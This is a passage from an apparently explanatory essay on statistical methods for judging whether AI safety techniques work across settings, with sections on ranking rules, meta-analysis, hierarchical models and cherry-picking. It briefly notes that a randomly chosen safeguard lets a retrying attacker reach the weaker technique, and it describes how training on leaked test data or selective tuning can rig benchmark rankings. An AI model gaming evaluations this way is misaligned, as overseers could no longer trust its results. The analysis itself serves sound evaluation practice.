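For users who want to avoid poor performance on any criterion, Rofin and colleagues recommend counting last places. This rule seems suited to safety, but it has two weaknesses. A last place means only that the other techniques in the table did better, so a technique can come last with an excellent score or second to last with a dangerous one. The rule also favours techniques that are never the best.

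An example in *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) shows the second weakness, as well as the opposite weakness in other rules. Suppose that 60% of users rank six models from *a* down to *f*, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. Bradley-Terry ranks them from *a* to *f*, so a minority user who tries the top three will find only the three models they like least. A second population in the paper has the same head-to-head results, but every user's favourite is among the top three. Any rule that uses only head-to-head totals, such as Borda, Copeland, Kemeny or maximin, must give the same result for both populations.

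If we replace users with settings, *a* is a technique that works best in 60% of settings and worst in 40%. If we then pick the technique with the fewest last places, we avoid *a* and choose *c*, which comes third in most settings and fourth in the rest. Whether that is wise depends on how many harmful outputs *c* produces where it comes fourth, which we can't tell from the rankings.

Some researchers have given up on picking a single winner. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, study a rule that gives each model a probability. Let $M_{ij}$ be the share of comparisons that model $i$ wins against model $j$, minus the share it loses. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities $p$ that solves

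$$\max_p \min_q \; p^\top M q$$

where $q$ is any rival or mixture of rivals. A model drawn at random with these probabilities wins at least as often as it loses, on average, whatever it faces. If one model beats every other by a majority, it gets all the probability. In the nine-task example, models 1, 2 and 3 get 5/9, 1/9 and 3/9. Against model 1, for instance, model 2 loses by three tasks and model 3 wins by one, and $\tfrac{1}{9}\times(-3) + \tfrac{3}{9}\times 1 = 0$. Model 4 gets no probability and leaves the other three unchanged. Khalaf and colleagues prove that adding inferior copies of a model never changes the probabilities of its rivals.

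A maximal lottery can still neglect a minority, because it uses pooled results. The researchers therefore define a *robust lottery*, which maximizes the worst result over a set $\mathcal{M}$ of plausible tables, each with a different mix of groups:

$$\max_p \min_{M \in \mathcal{M}} \min_q \; p^\top M q$$

The researchers tested the robust lottery on LMArena votes, grouped by the language of the prompt. The ordinary lottery gave all the probability to Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model overall. The robust lottery divided it among four models, which raised the win rate in the worst-served language group and slightly lowered it in the best-served ones. The robust lottery also held up better on votes that the researchers had set aside, where its win rate differed from that on the original votes by about 2 percentage points, compared with 6 for the ordinary lottery.

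In the constructed example, technique A wins eight settings to two, so the ordinary lottery always chooses it. If text and vision-language settings count as separate groups, A's win rate in its worse group, vision-language, is zero. A robust lottery that allows for any mix of the two groups would choose A half the time and the baseline half the time. In the vision-language settings, its choice would lose to the baseline half the time and tie with it otherwise, which is a win rate of 25% if a tie counts as half a win. In the text settings, its choice would also have a 25% win rate against A.

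The lottery is a poor way to run a safeguard. A deployer that can tell whether a request contains an image should use A for text and the baseline for images. If the technique is drawn at random for each request, an attacker who keeps retrying will eventually get the weaker one. The lottery makes more sense as a shortlist. Any technique with a positive probability deserves closer study, and the groups show where to look.

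All these rules also ignore how bad the worst result is. In the constructed example, A trails the baseline by at most 6 points, in V2, and the baseline trails A by as much as 8, in L5. Someone who wants to minimize the largest shortfall would choose A, though by only 2 points.

### More varied tests, less stable rankings

A claim that a technique works across models, modalities and concepts is more impressive when the settings differ a lot. But in a 2024 study of seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that use win rates, Zhang and Hardt found that rankings from more varied benchmarks also change more easily.

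They measured *diversity* by how much the tasks disagree about the ranking. With $n$ tasks and $m$ models, let $R_i$ be the sum of model $i$'s places over all tasks and $\bar R$ the average of these sums. Then

$$W = 1 - \frac{12\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)^2}{n^2(m^3 - m)}$$

The diversity measure $W$ is 0 if every task gives the same ranking and close to 1 if the rankings have almost nothing in common. It is 0.96 in the nine-task example.

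*Sensitivity* is how much the final ranking can shift after changes the researchers consider irrelevant. For benchmarks that average scores, they replaced some of the correct answers in each task with random ones. This shrinks the gaps between models on that task but should preserve their order, so it amounts to giving the task less weight. For win-rate benchmarks, they ranked the top fifth of the models and then added some of the others. In both cases, they used an algorithm to search for the changes that would disturb the ranking most. They recorded the share of model pairs that swapped order and the largest move in rank by any model, as a fraction of the largest possible.

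For the score-based benchmarks, the correlation with diversity was 0.96 for swapped pairs and 0.77 for the largest move. For the win-rate benchmarks, the figures were 0.61 and 0.50. Two of the score-based benchmarks show the contrast:

| | Tasks | Models | Diversity | Pairs that swapped | Largest move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLM | 6 | 100 | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |
| SuperGLUE | 8 | 28 | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |

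OpenLLM mixes common sense, mathematics and science questions, while SuperGLUE's tasks are more alike. Almost anyone could submit a model to OpenLLM, but SuperGLUE had stricter entry rules, so the difference in stability may come partly from the models submitted.

It is debatable whether these changes are irrelevant. The search could randomize about 99% of a task's answers, which is close to deleting the task, and nobody should expect a ranking to stay the same after losing most of its tasks. A milder version is more worrying because 13% of pairs could still swap, and one model could still move by 45% of the maximum, when every OpenLLM task kept at least half of its original answers. The results for win-rate benchmarks look worse than they are. In more than half of them, some model moved at least half the possible distance, but seven of the eleven cover only 26 models each, so the top fifth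 is about five models and half the possible distance is two places.

The constructed example has the same weakness on a small scale. A's average effect is +6 in the text settings and −4 in the vision-language settings. If vision-language settings have a share $v$ of the total weight, the overall average is

$$6(1 - v) - 4v = 6 - 10v$$

A leads as long as $v$, the weight on image settings, is below 60%. The published average uses 20% only because two of the ten settings involve images. If 70% of a product's requests include an image, the same results give an average of −1, so A trails.

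### How many datasets it takes to rig a ranking

Developers can also change a ranking by training on the test. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* calculates the minimum number of a benchmark's datasets that a developer must train on to move a chosen model to first place. It assumes that the model gets a perfect score on those datasets and the same score as before on the rest. The calculation was done for each of 22 models on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, and each of 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks.

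| Rule | MMLU: subjects needed (median model) | BIG-Bench Hard: tasks needed (median model) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Majority in each pair | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

Under the mean score, the developer's best strategy is to train on the datasets with the most room for improvement until the gains cover the model's deficit. A perfect score on a task where everyone else gets 40% raises the average a lot, but it raises the win rate no more than a narrow first place would. To raise its win rate enough, a model has to overtake its rivals on many tasks.

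These numbers describe a typical model, and strong models can reach first place by training on fewer subjects. Under the mean score, 14% of the models on MMLU could reach first place by training on leaked data from five subjects or fewer, although the uncertainty range is 0% to 32% because there are so few models. Real training on leaked data would raise scores less than the researchers assumed, and it could lower them elsewhere.

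The win rate is thus the hardest of these rules to rig by training on the test, but it is among the easiest to distort by adding competitors. The evaluation suite HELM first used win rates because its tests have different scales. In 2025, one of its leaderboards switched to mean scores because a model's win rate depends on which other models are included.

Safety researchers can tune a technique to the test without any training, for example by choosing the steering strength or a probe's threshold after seeing the results. In the constructed example, suppose the baseline's developers could gain 20 points in any setting they tuned for. They would tie with A on the mean score by tuning for two settings, but they would need to tune for three to tie on wins.

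### Three tests of a claimed win

Oh turned the properties that readers expect of a "state of the art" result into three tests. All of them use the difference $\delta_d$ between the two models on each dataset $d$. The winner by mean score should pass each of the following:

- **Effect size:** the mean of the differences, divided by their standard deviation across datasets, is above 0.2.
- **Win rate:** the model wins on more than 60% of the datasets.
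- **Breakdown point:** reversing the result requires removing more than 20% of the datasets, starting with the model's best ones.

Oh applied the tests to ten public leaderboards for language, speech, images, video, tabular data and forecasting. On most of them, he compared every pair among the top 20 models. Of the 1,702 comparisons, 52% failed at least one test. The failure rate ranged from 39% on HELM's version of MMLU to 75% on a forecasting leaderboard, and it was below 50% on four of the ten. It also changed with the metric. For the same forecasting models and datasets, it was 62% with average error and 75% with squared error, which gives a few large misses more influence.

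Oh drew samples of between 7 and 57 subjects from MMLU and found that the failure rate stayed about the same as the number of subjects grew. He concludes that tasks in the same benchmark are too similar to count as independent evidence. They may be, but the failure rate would probably stay about the same even with fully independent tasks, because all three measures are ratios that settle at a fixed value as the number of tasks grows. If a model's true effect size is 0.1, a thousand tasks will estimate it more precisely, but the model will still fail. More tasks make it clearer whether the average difference is real, but they don't make the difference larger or more consistent.

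The tests work equally well for safety techniques. The table applies them to the constructed example and to Wang and colleagues' results for CAM-Steer and AdaSteer on Qwen3-8B.

| Test | Threshold | A against the baseline | CAM-Steer against AdaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect size | 0.2 | 4 / 4.47 = 0.89 | 3.07 / 6.11 = 0.50 |
| Win rate | 0.6 | 8 of 10 = 0.8 | 3 of 7 = 0.43 |
| Breakdown point | 0.2 | 7 of 10 = 0.7 | 2 of 7 = 0.29 |

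CAM-Steer fails on win rate. It barely passes on breakdown point, because its lead disappears without the hate and privacy categories. A passes everything easily. It still leads without its six best settings, and the result reverses only when a seventh is removed.

Yet the tests don't account for the most important fact about A, that both of its losses involve images. They use the ten differences without their labels, so they would give the same values if the losses had come from two unrelated text settings. They also describe only the settings already tested and don't give the probability that A would win in a new one. For a deployer whose product handles images, the two vision-language results are more informative than A's three passes.

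### From models to techniques

Nearly all of these studies rank models rather than safety techniques, which developers add to models. The mathematics still applies completely, because the calculations don't depend on what the rows of the table represent.

The measured rates carry over less well. Oh compared the leading models on each board, which are often very close. On MMLU, the top two differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A new safety technique may be far ahead of a weak baseline and would then pass more often. But the leaderboards most like a comparison of techniques did worse. On TabArena, which ranks methods for learning from tables of data, 58–61% of comparisons failed a test, compared with 39–44% on the two language-model boards. Oh attributes this to different families of methods working best on different kinds of data. Steering methods, probes and filters could easily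 each work best in different settings too, but three TabArena leaderboards are weak evidence about safety.

Anyone may be able to add a model to a public leaderboard, whereas researchers who propose a technique compare it with fewer rivals and usually choose all of them. If they report each technique's effect against a fixed baseline, as is possible with Wang and colleagues' data, readers can compare any two techniques without the others affecting the result.

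Settings in safety research also come in groups. In the CAM-Steer experiments, a technique that failed on one model could lose seven settings at once. Removing settings one at a time, as Oh's breakdown test does, can therefore make a result look more robust than it is. Removing a whole model or modality is more informative. In the constructed example, reversing A's lead requires removing seven individual settings but only one modality.

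In *Who is the Winning Algorithm?*, Painsky (2026) studies methods instead of finished models, and asks which learning algorithm is most likely to come first on the next dataset. The simplest estimate is the share of datasets each algorithm has won. Painsky argues that second and third places are informative too. In one of his examples, three algorithms compete on five datasets. The first wins once and comes second four times, the second wins twice and comes third three times, and the third wins twice, comes second once and comes third twice. Counting only wins gives them chances of 20%, 40% and 40%. Painsky's most cautious formula weights each algorithm's share of first places by $1 - 1/(2n+2)$, where $n$ is the number of datasets, and its share of second places by the remaining $1/(2n+2)$. This changes the estimates to 25%, 37% and 38%.

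For the constructed example, the same formula gives A a 77% chance of winning the next setting, below its win rate of 80%. But Painsky assumes that every dataset is drawn independently from the same source, so the 77% figure does not apply if the deployer knows that the next setting involves images.

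## What meta-analysis says about the next setting

Painsky's formula gives A's chance of winning the next setting, but a deployer also needs to know how large a loss could be and how much can be concluded from ten results. Medical researchers face the same problem when ten trials of a drug disagree and a doctor at an eleventh hospital has to decide whether to prescribe it. They use meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of separate studies. For a safety technique, each setting is treated as a study. *An Overview of Meta-Analytic Methods for Economic Research* (Haghnejad and Farahati, 2024) traces one of the earliest uses of meta-analysis to 1904, when Karl Pearson pooled several studies of a typhoid vaccine.

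### What a count of wins can prove

Medical reviewers also used to count wins, a practice called vote counting. In a common version, reviewers sort studies by whether they found a significant benefit, a significant harm or no clear difference, and the largest group determines the conclusion. A difference is significant if chance alone would rarely produce one that large. Larry Hedges and Ingram Olkin, whose 1985 textbook Haghnejad and Farahati credit with giving meta-analysis a rigorous framework, objected that vote counting can get worse as evidence accumulates. A small study often misses a real effect, and each miss counts as a vote for no difference.

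AI experiments can be too small to detect a real gain reliably. Wang and colleagues used 200 prompts for each cell of their steering table. If a technique raises the share of harmful prompts that a model withstands from 86% to 89%, a standard test on two separate samples of 200 prompts would detect that gain only about 15% of the time. In a vote count across ten such settings, "no clear difference" would very probably be the most common result, and across a hundred it almost certainly would be, even though the technique works in all of them. The first randomized trial of aspirin for preventing further heart attacks also found a possible benefit that was not statistically significant. Its investigators later combined it with other trials instead of counting it as a failure.

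A win rate avoids this fault, because any gain counts as a win, however small. But it leaves out how large and how precise each result is, so it takes many settings to show anything. If A and the baseline were equally likely to win each setting, one or the other would win at least eight out of ten about 11% of the time. Researchers usually want that figure to be below 5%, so A's eight wins alone don't rule out luck.

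Even a perfect record proves less than it seems to. If A loses in a share $q$ of all similar settings, its chance of winning $k$ settings in a row is $(1-q)^k$. The largest $q$ that a perfect record leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$q_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/k}$$

| Record | Share of similar settings that A could still lose |
|---|---|
| 8 wins out of 10 | up to 51% |
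| 6 out of 6 | up to 39% |
| 10 out of 10 | up to 26% |
| 20 out of 20 | up to 14% |
| 59 out of 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 out of 299 | just under 1% |

(The first row uses the corresponding formula for a record with losses.) The steering method in *Chain of Risk* won all six comparisons, but it could still lose more than a third of similar ones. Few papers on safety techniques have close to 59 separate settings. These limits also depend only on the sign of the effect, so they treat a loss of half a point and a loss of 50 points the same.

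### The random-effects model

Meta-analysis uses the size and precision of each result. The usual model for effects that may vary is

$$y_i = \theta_i + \varepsilon_i, \qquad \theta_i = \mu + u_i$$

where $y_i$ is the measured effect in setting $i$ and $\theta_i$ is the true effect. The measurement error $\varepsilon_i$ has a known standard error $s_i$. The term $u_i$ is the amount by which the true effect in that setting differs from the mean $\mu$, and its standard deviation is $\tau$. The model assumes that both terms follow a bell curve.

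The first step is to check whether the results scatter more than measurement error would explain. With weights $w_i = 1/s_i^2$ and weighted average $\bar y$,

$$Q = \sum_i w_i (y_i - \bar y)^2, \qquad I^2 = \frac{Q-(k-1)}{Q}, \qquad \hat\tau^2 = \frac{Q-(k-1)}{\sum w_i - \sum w_i^2 / \sum w_i}$$

If all $k$ true effects were equal, $Q$ would be about $k-1$. $I^2$ estimates the share of the scatter that comes from real differences between settings. If $Q$ is below $k-1$, analysts set both $I^2$ and $\hat\tau^2$ to zero.

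In the constructed example, every standard error is 2, so every weight is 1/4 and the weighted average is 4, the same as the simple one. The squared distances from 4 add up to 180, which gives $Q = 180/4 = 45$, compared with the 9 expected from chance. So $I^2$ is 36/45, or 80%. The estimate of $\tau^2$ is 36/2.25 = 16, which makes $\tau$ 4 points. (Readers who check this against the two papers by Nagashima and colleagues cited below will find a plus sign in the denominator, where there should be a minus.)

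The second step is to calculate the two ranges. The standard error of the mean now has to allow for both kinds of variation:

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum 1/(s_i^2+\hat\tau^2)}}$$

$$\text{confidence interval: } \hat\mu \pm t_{k-1}\,\text{SE}, \qquad \text{prediction interval: } \hat\mu \pm t_{k-2}\sqrt{\hat\tau^2+\text{SE}^2}$$

The multiplier $t$ comes from a standard table and is larger when there are fewer settings. Here SE is $\sqrt{20/10} = 1.41$. The 95% confidence interval uses nine degrees of freedom, so $t$ is 2.26 and the interval is 0.8 to 7.2. The 95% prediction interval uses eight, so $t$ is 2.31 and the interval is −5.8 to 13.8.

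A is therefore very probably better on average over settings like these, but it could easily do worse than the baseline in the next one. Under the same model, A has an 81% chance of a positive true effect there and about a 3% chance of doing more than 5 points worse than the baseline. Even with a thousand settings, the prediction interval would be about −3.8 to 11.8 if the estimates of $\mu$ and $\tau$ stayed the same.

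The same thing happens with real data. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) examine the language model Qwen-3.8-27b before and after extra reinforcement training. The model acted as an agent, using software tools to complete business tasks in five scenarios, such as booking and banking support. The trained version succeeded more often in all five, by between 3.9 and 14.5 percentage points, and each gain had a standard error of about one point. The formulas above give an average gain of 9.0 points, with a confidence interval of about 4 to 14 and a prediction interval of about −4 to 22. So even after five clear wins, the training could lower the success rate in a sixth scenario. The prediction interval is wide partly because there are only five scenarios, which raises $t$ to 3.18. The training may also have made the model worse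 at some tasks within the five scenarios. The observed success rate fell on 126 of the 507 tasks, though some of those drops must be due to chance.

Prediction intervals from a few settings can be too narrow because the formula treats $\hat\tau$ as nearly exact. In the constructed example, the scatter is compatible with any $\tau$ from about 2.3 to 7.9. Nagashima, Noma and Furukawa (2019), in *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis*, simulated many meta-analyses and found that with few studies, the standard interval often had too high a chance of missing the new effect. In *pimeta*, Nagashima, Noma and Furukawa (2021) report that it was accurate only with more than 25 studies and at least moderate heterogeneity. They propose drawing many plausible values of $\tau$, simulating a new study for each, and taking the middle 95% of the simulated effects. In their simulations, this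 worked with as few as three studies. The range of −5.8 to 13.8 is thus probably somewhat too narrow, even if the model's assumptions hold.

Its upper end is also strange, because A's largest gain in any setting was 8 points and nothing in the data suggests that it could gain 13. The model allows for such a gain because it fits one symmetrical bell curve to all ten results, and the two low results widen the curve in both directions.

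### Separating text from images

Both of A's losses came in vision-language settings, and a separate analysis of each modality gives a very different picture.

| | Average | $Q$ (expected from chance) | $\tau$ | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten settings | 4 | 45 (9) | 4 | 0.8 to 7.2 | −5.8 to 13.8 |
| Eight language settings | 6 | 3 (7) | 0 | 4.3 to 7.7 | 4.3 to 7.7 |
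| Two vision-language settings | −4 | 2 (1) | 2 | −29 to 21 | cannot be calculated |

Someone deploying a text-only product now has a much better forecast. The language results vary less than we would expect from chance alone, so there is no detectable heterogeneity, and the next language setting should bring a gain of roughly 4 to 8 points. Eight noisy results can't prove that the true effects are identical, and $\tau$ could be as high as 1.8. But even then, the prediction interval would be about 1 to 11 points, entirely above zero.

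For a product that handles images, the best estimate is a loss of 4 points. With only two settings, $t$ is 12.7, so the confidence interval is extremely wide. The prediction interval can't be computed, because it needs $k-2$ degrees of freedom and here that is zero. An analyst could narrow the confidence interval to between −6.8 and −1.2 by assuming that the true effect is the same in every vision-language setting, but two results are not enough to justify that assumption. The overall average of 4 is a poor estimate for either product.

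Chance would almost never produce a $Q$ of 45, so the effects really do vary. It is less clear that images are the reason. The difference between the two groups accounts for 40 of the 45 points, but that is weaker evidence that modality matters if somebody thought of the split only after seeing which settings A lost.

Ten settings contain 45 possible pairs, so if modality were irrelevant, the two worst results would still have a 1 in 45 chance (2%) of falling on the two vision-language settings. Those settings might also share a model, a dataset, a language or an unusual prompt length. An analyst who checks ten such properties, each picking out a different pair, has a 10 in 45 chance (22%) of finding one that seems to explain the losses, even if none of them matters. Modality is one of the first properties anyone would check, so 2% is probably closer to the right figure, but the published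 results aren't enough to be sure.

New data can test whether A does worse than the baseline on images. Researchers could choose five new vision-language settings before running A on any of them, using different models and datasets from those in V1 and V2. If A's effect in the new settings averaged −4 with the same scatter as before, the 95% confidence interval would be −7.5 to −0.5. That would be good evidence that A does worse, and nobody could attribute it to a search for explanations.

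### Settings that share a model or a dataset

So far, the calculations have treated the ten settings as ten separate pieces of evidence. In practice, settings often share a model family, a dataset or the judge that scores the replies, and any peculiarity of the shared part affects all of them. Suppose there are $F$ families of $m$ settings each, and the effects within a family have correlation $\rho$. Their average is then only as precise as the average of

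$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{Fm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent settings. For ten settings in two families of five, with a correlation of 0.5, this gives 10/3, or about 3.3. If the constructed settings had that structure, the standard error of the average would grow by a factor of $\sqrt 3$ and the confidence interval would widen from 0.8–7.2 to about −1.5–9.5. It should really be wider still, because two families provide very little information about how much families differ.

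Further settings from the same two families would add less and less, and no number of them would be worth more than $F/\rho$ independent settings, which is four here. The 21 settings in Wang and colleagues' steering experiments come from only three models. If the correlation within each model were 0.5, they would be worth about five independent settings, though the true correlation may be higher or lower.

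Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, derive that ignoring positive correlation between tasks understates the uncertainty of an average. They also show that ignoring positive correlation between the two systems being compared overstates the uncertainty of their difference. If A and the baseline find the same prompts difficult, an unusually hard set of prompts lowers both scores, and the error partly cancels in the difference. With equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is about 70% of its value for independent scores. Researchers should therefore test both techniques on the same prompts, but spread those prompts over unrelated settings.

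A more basic mistake is to count repeated runs as new tasks. AI agents behave differently each time, so researchers often run each task many times. Milletarì and Kundu simulated an agent that attempted 20 tasks 20 times each and succeeded on 48% of the attempts. If an analyst treats the 400 attempts as 400 independent tasks, the standard error is 0.025, and the 95% interval for success on similar tasks is about 43% to 53%. If the analyst treats them as 20 tasks, the standard error is 0.073 and the interval is 34% to 63%. The correct variance is

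$$\frac{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/N}{M}$$

where $M$ is the number of tasks, $N$ is the number of runs per task, $\tau$ is the spread of the true success rates, and $\sigma^2$ is the average variance of a single run. Increasing $N$ reduces only the second term. When the simulated agent made 100 attempts at each task, the mistaken standard error kept shrinking, but the correct one hardly moved.

More tasks don't always help either. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, studied leaderboards on which each entry combines a language model with a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and carries out its actions. They wanted to know how reliably the leaderboards rank the models themselves. Their measure of reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between models:

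$$\frac{V_{\text{model}}}{V_{\text{model}} + \dfrac{V_{\text{task}}}{T} + \dfrac{V_{\text{scaffold}}}{S} + \dfrac{V_{\text{rest}}}{TS}}$$

Here $V_{\text{model}}$ is the variance between models, while $V_{\text{task}}$ and $V_{\text{scaffold}}$ reflect how some models suit particular tasks or scaffolds. The last term is leftover variation, and $T$ and $S$ are the numbers of tasks and scaffolds. As the number of tasks grows, the two terms divided by $T$ shrink toward zero, but the scaffold term doesn't change. Most of the nine benchmarks in the main analysis had only two scaffolds, and the rest had three. Even infinitely many similar tasks would have raised reliability by at most 0.097. On one web-browsing benchmark, reliability would have risen from 0.148 to 0.153.

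Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks, by contrast, raised the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. The resulting model rankings also agreed better with four other benchmarks than a simple average of scores did, though each comparison covered only 6 to 20 models. The estimates behind all these figures are rough because there were so few scaffolds, but the pattern follows from the formula.

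The models a safety technique runs on correspond to scaffolds. Testing the technique on ten thousand more prompts with the same three models would measure its effect on those models very precisely, but its effect on a fourth model would remain nearly as uncertain as before.

Zhang and Hardt found that more varied benchmarks give less stable rankings, which seems to conflict with Hardy and colleagues' result, but the two studies define stability differently. Zhang and Hardt changed the weight of tasks within a fixed benchmark, which moves the ranking more when the tasks produce different rankings. Hardy and colleagues estimated how well a ranking would hold up on new benchmarks of the same general kind. A narrow benchmark can be stable in the first sense but not the second, because all its tasks share the same bias. The second sense is more relevant to predicting results in a new setting.

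### Prediction without a bell curve

If the new setting is exchangeable with the ten in the constructed example, its measured effect is equally likely to take any of the eleven places when all eleven effects are put in order. It has a 1 in 11 chance of being the lowest and the same chance of being the highest, so the chance that it falls between −6 and 8 is 9 in 11, or 82%. This simpler method doesn't require a bell curve or an estimate of $\tau$. It is the core of conformal prediction, a family of methods that use past results to put limits on the next one.

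Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, use it to predict a model's rank on an unseen task. For each existing task, they test every pair of models and count how many are clearly better and how many clearly worse than the model in question. This gives a range of possible ranks for each task. They then sort the lower ends of these ranges, sort the upper ends, and cut off a chosen share of the extremes. If the new task comes from the same distribution as the old ones, they prove that

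$$P(\text{the new rank lies in the interval}) \geq 1 - \alpha_{\text{task}} - \alpha_{\text{board}}$$

where $\alpha_{\text{task}}$ is the error rate allowed within each task and $\alpha_{\text{board}}$ is the error rate allowed across tasks.

The guarantee is weaker when there are few tasks. With $N$ tasks, $\alpha_{\text{board}}$ has to be at least $2/(N+1)$, or the interval includes every rank. For ten tasks that minimum is 0.18, so with the usual 5% error within tasks, the method can guarantee at most 77%. An $\alpha_{\text{board}}$ of 5% requires at least 39 tasks. To keep the intervals short, Neuhof and Benjamini allow a 50% error across tasks in their examples, one with 51 datasets and another with 47 exam subjects, which leaves a guarantee of 45%. When they checked the intervals from the 47 subjects on ten others, all 15 models met that standard on average.

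Ranks also leave out a lot of information. With two techniques, as in the constructed example, the interval would just be "first or second". In Neuhof and Benjamini's study of methods for tabular data, RealMLP and CatBoost have identical intervals, but RealMLP's rank is more predictable on tasks that involve estimating a number, and CatBoost's on tasks that involve choosing among several categories. Someone who knows what kind of task comes next can therefore predict a method's rank better than the overall interval does, as with text and images.

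### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model handles groups of settings directly. It has a layer for each level of the data, such as prompts within a dataset, datasets within a modality and modalities within the whole experiment, and estimates all the layers together. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework of this kind from the UK AI Security Institute, designed for evaluations that are nested, variable and too expensive to repeat many times. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) explains that the framework is Bayesian, so it starts from a prior distribution and produces a full range of plausible values for each quantity. The same paper describes an alternative from a report by Miller at Anthropic, which keeps the ordinary average and enlarges its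 standard error to allow for related questions.

The main tool of a hierarchical model is partial pooling, in which each setting's estimate moves towards the average of its group. In the simplest version, the estimate for setting $i$ is

$$\hat\theta_i = B\,y_i + (1-B)\,\hat\mu, \qquad B = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s_i^2}$$

With $\tau = 4$ and a standard error of 2, $B$ is 0.8. The estimate for V2 moves from −6 to −4, and the estimate for L5 moves from 8 to 7.2. If the model has separate groups for text and images, the V2 estimate is pulled towards −4 instead of 4 and becomes −5, while all the language estimates become 6. Partial pooling across the wrong groups can therefore make a dangerous setting look safer. A full Bayesian model would also include uncertainty about $\tau$ and the group averages in the result.

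Priors need the same scrutiny. Longjohn and colleagues demonstrate the benefits of a hierarchical model using two simulated AI models on three tasks. Model B is truly better, but only on the first task, which has 200 questions. An ordinary resampling method gives an interval that includes zero, while the hierarchical analysis correctly shows that B is better. But its prior already assumed accuracies of about 52.5% for B and 50% for A, with as much weight as 4,000 questions per task, so this result was to be expected. If a developer built its belief in its own safety technique into a prior in the same way, the analysis could confirm that belief with very little data.

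Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues respond to this problem by using a set of plausible priors and reporting the range of results. They also weight each type of task by how often users ask for it, which they say neither HiBayES nor Miller's method does explicitly. In the constructed example, those weights determine whether A does better overall.

### Who chooses the settings

All these methods take the list of settings as given, but the researchers who propose a technique usually choose the settings, the rival techniques and how much to tune each one. If A were no better than the baseline, and its developers tried it in 20 settings, it would win in about ten by chance. A paper that reported only those ten would show A winning every time, which would count as strong evidence under the formulas above.

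In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) measured how much the choice of datasets can favor a forecasting method. They ran 13 methods on the same datasets and looked for the subset that made each method look best.

| Datasets reported | Methods that could appear best | Methods that could appear in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54% | 92% |
| 4 | 46% | 77% |

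Papers in this field typically report results on three to six datasets. With the most favourable choice of six, 77% of the methods could appear in the top three. Two neural networks in the study, Informer and TCN, ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the dataset, but Informer could appear best on five well-chosen datasets and TCN on six. These figures assume the most favourable selection, and researchers may not select this way. Some unrepresentative choices are innocent, such as reusing the datasets from earlier papers.

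Some evidence about published practice comes from feature selection, the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing which columns of a dataset a model should use. *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (Ebiele, Bendechache and Brennan, 2026) examined 28 papers from 1994 to 2025. On average, a paper's new methods beat all the competing methods on 78% of the datasets it used.

| Period | Average number of datasets | Average number of rivals | Average win rate |
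|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 100% |
| 2010s | 6.9 | 2.9 | 76% |
| 2020s | 11.0 | 7.7 | 69% |

Win rates fell as the comparisons grew, which fits the idea that small comparisons are easy to win by selection. The fall could also have occurred because beating eight rivals is harder than beating two, and because there is less room for improvement as a field matures. Together, the numbers of datasets, rivals and new methods explained only a third of the variation in win rates. Ebiele and colleagues also used each paper's most favourable configuration, which raises all the figures. Still, a method that was only as good as its eight rivals would come first on about one dataset in nine, far below 69%. The researchers add that independent comparisons of the same methods give more mixed results.

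The choice of baseline can matter as much as the choice of data. Only six of the 28 papers compared the new method with doing no feature selection and using all the columns. In those six, the new method beat the other selection methods chosen for comparison on an average of 85% of datasets, but beat using all the columns on only 74%. A safety technique can likewise beat several other techniques in settings where the unmodified model does better than all of them, so a results table should always include the unmodified model.

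Tuning is harder for readers to see. Ebiele and colleagues describe a case in which researchers reported that their new neural-network method beat two standard methods based on decision trees. The researchers had searched a smaller range of options for the tree methods than an earlier study that had found those methods better. The same thing can happen with steering. Suppose A's developers try five equally good steering strengths in each setting, report the best, and leave the baseline at its default. In the constructed example, this selection would add about 1.6 points to A's average gain if half the variance of each measured difference comes from A's own score and the errors at the five strengths are independent.

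Medical researchers can use a funnel plot, which plots each study's effect against its precision, to detect missing results. If small studies with disappointing results have gone unpublished, the plot has a gap on one side. This works poorly within a single AI paper, where every setting often has the same number of prompts. In the constructed example, all the standard errors are equal, so the plot would be a flat row of points. Researchers can better protect against missing results by publishing the list of settings, the baselines and the tuning budget before they run the comparison, or by having someone with no stake in the result choose them.

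### The assumption behind every interval

Every forecast in this section assumes the next setting is exchangeable with the tested ones. The limit on losses after a perfect record assumes the new setting has the same chance of a loss as the others. The random-effects model assumes the new true effect comes from the same bell curve. The conformal method doesn't assume a bell curve, but it still assumes the new result is equally likely to have any rank among the results. Hierarchical models need exchangeability only within each group, but someone has to decide which group the new setting belongs to.

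In an opinion survey, random sampling justifies this assumption, but nobody draws safety settings at random from all future deployments. Researchers choose models they can access and datasets that already exist, and a larger experiment whose settings were chosen the same way would have the same gaps. As Milletarì and Kundu point out, extra runs cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

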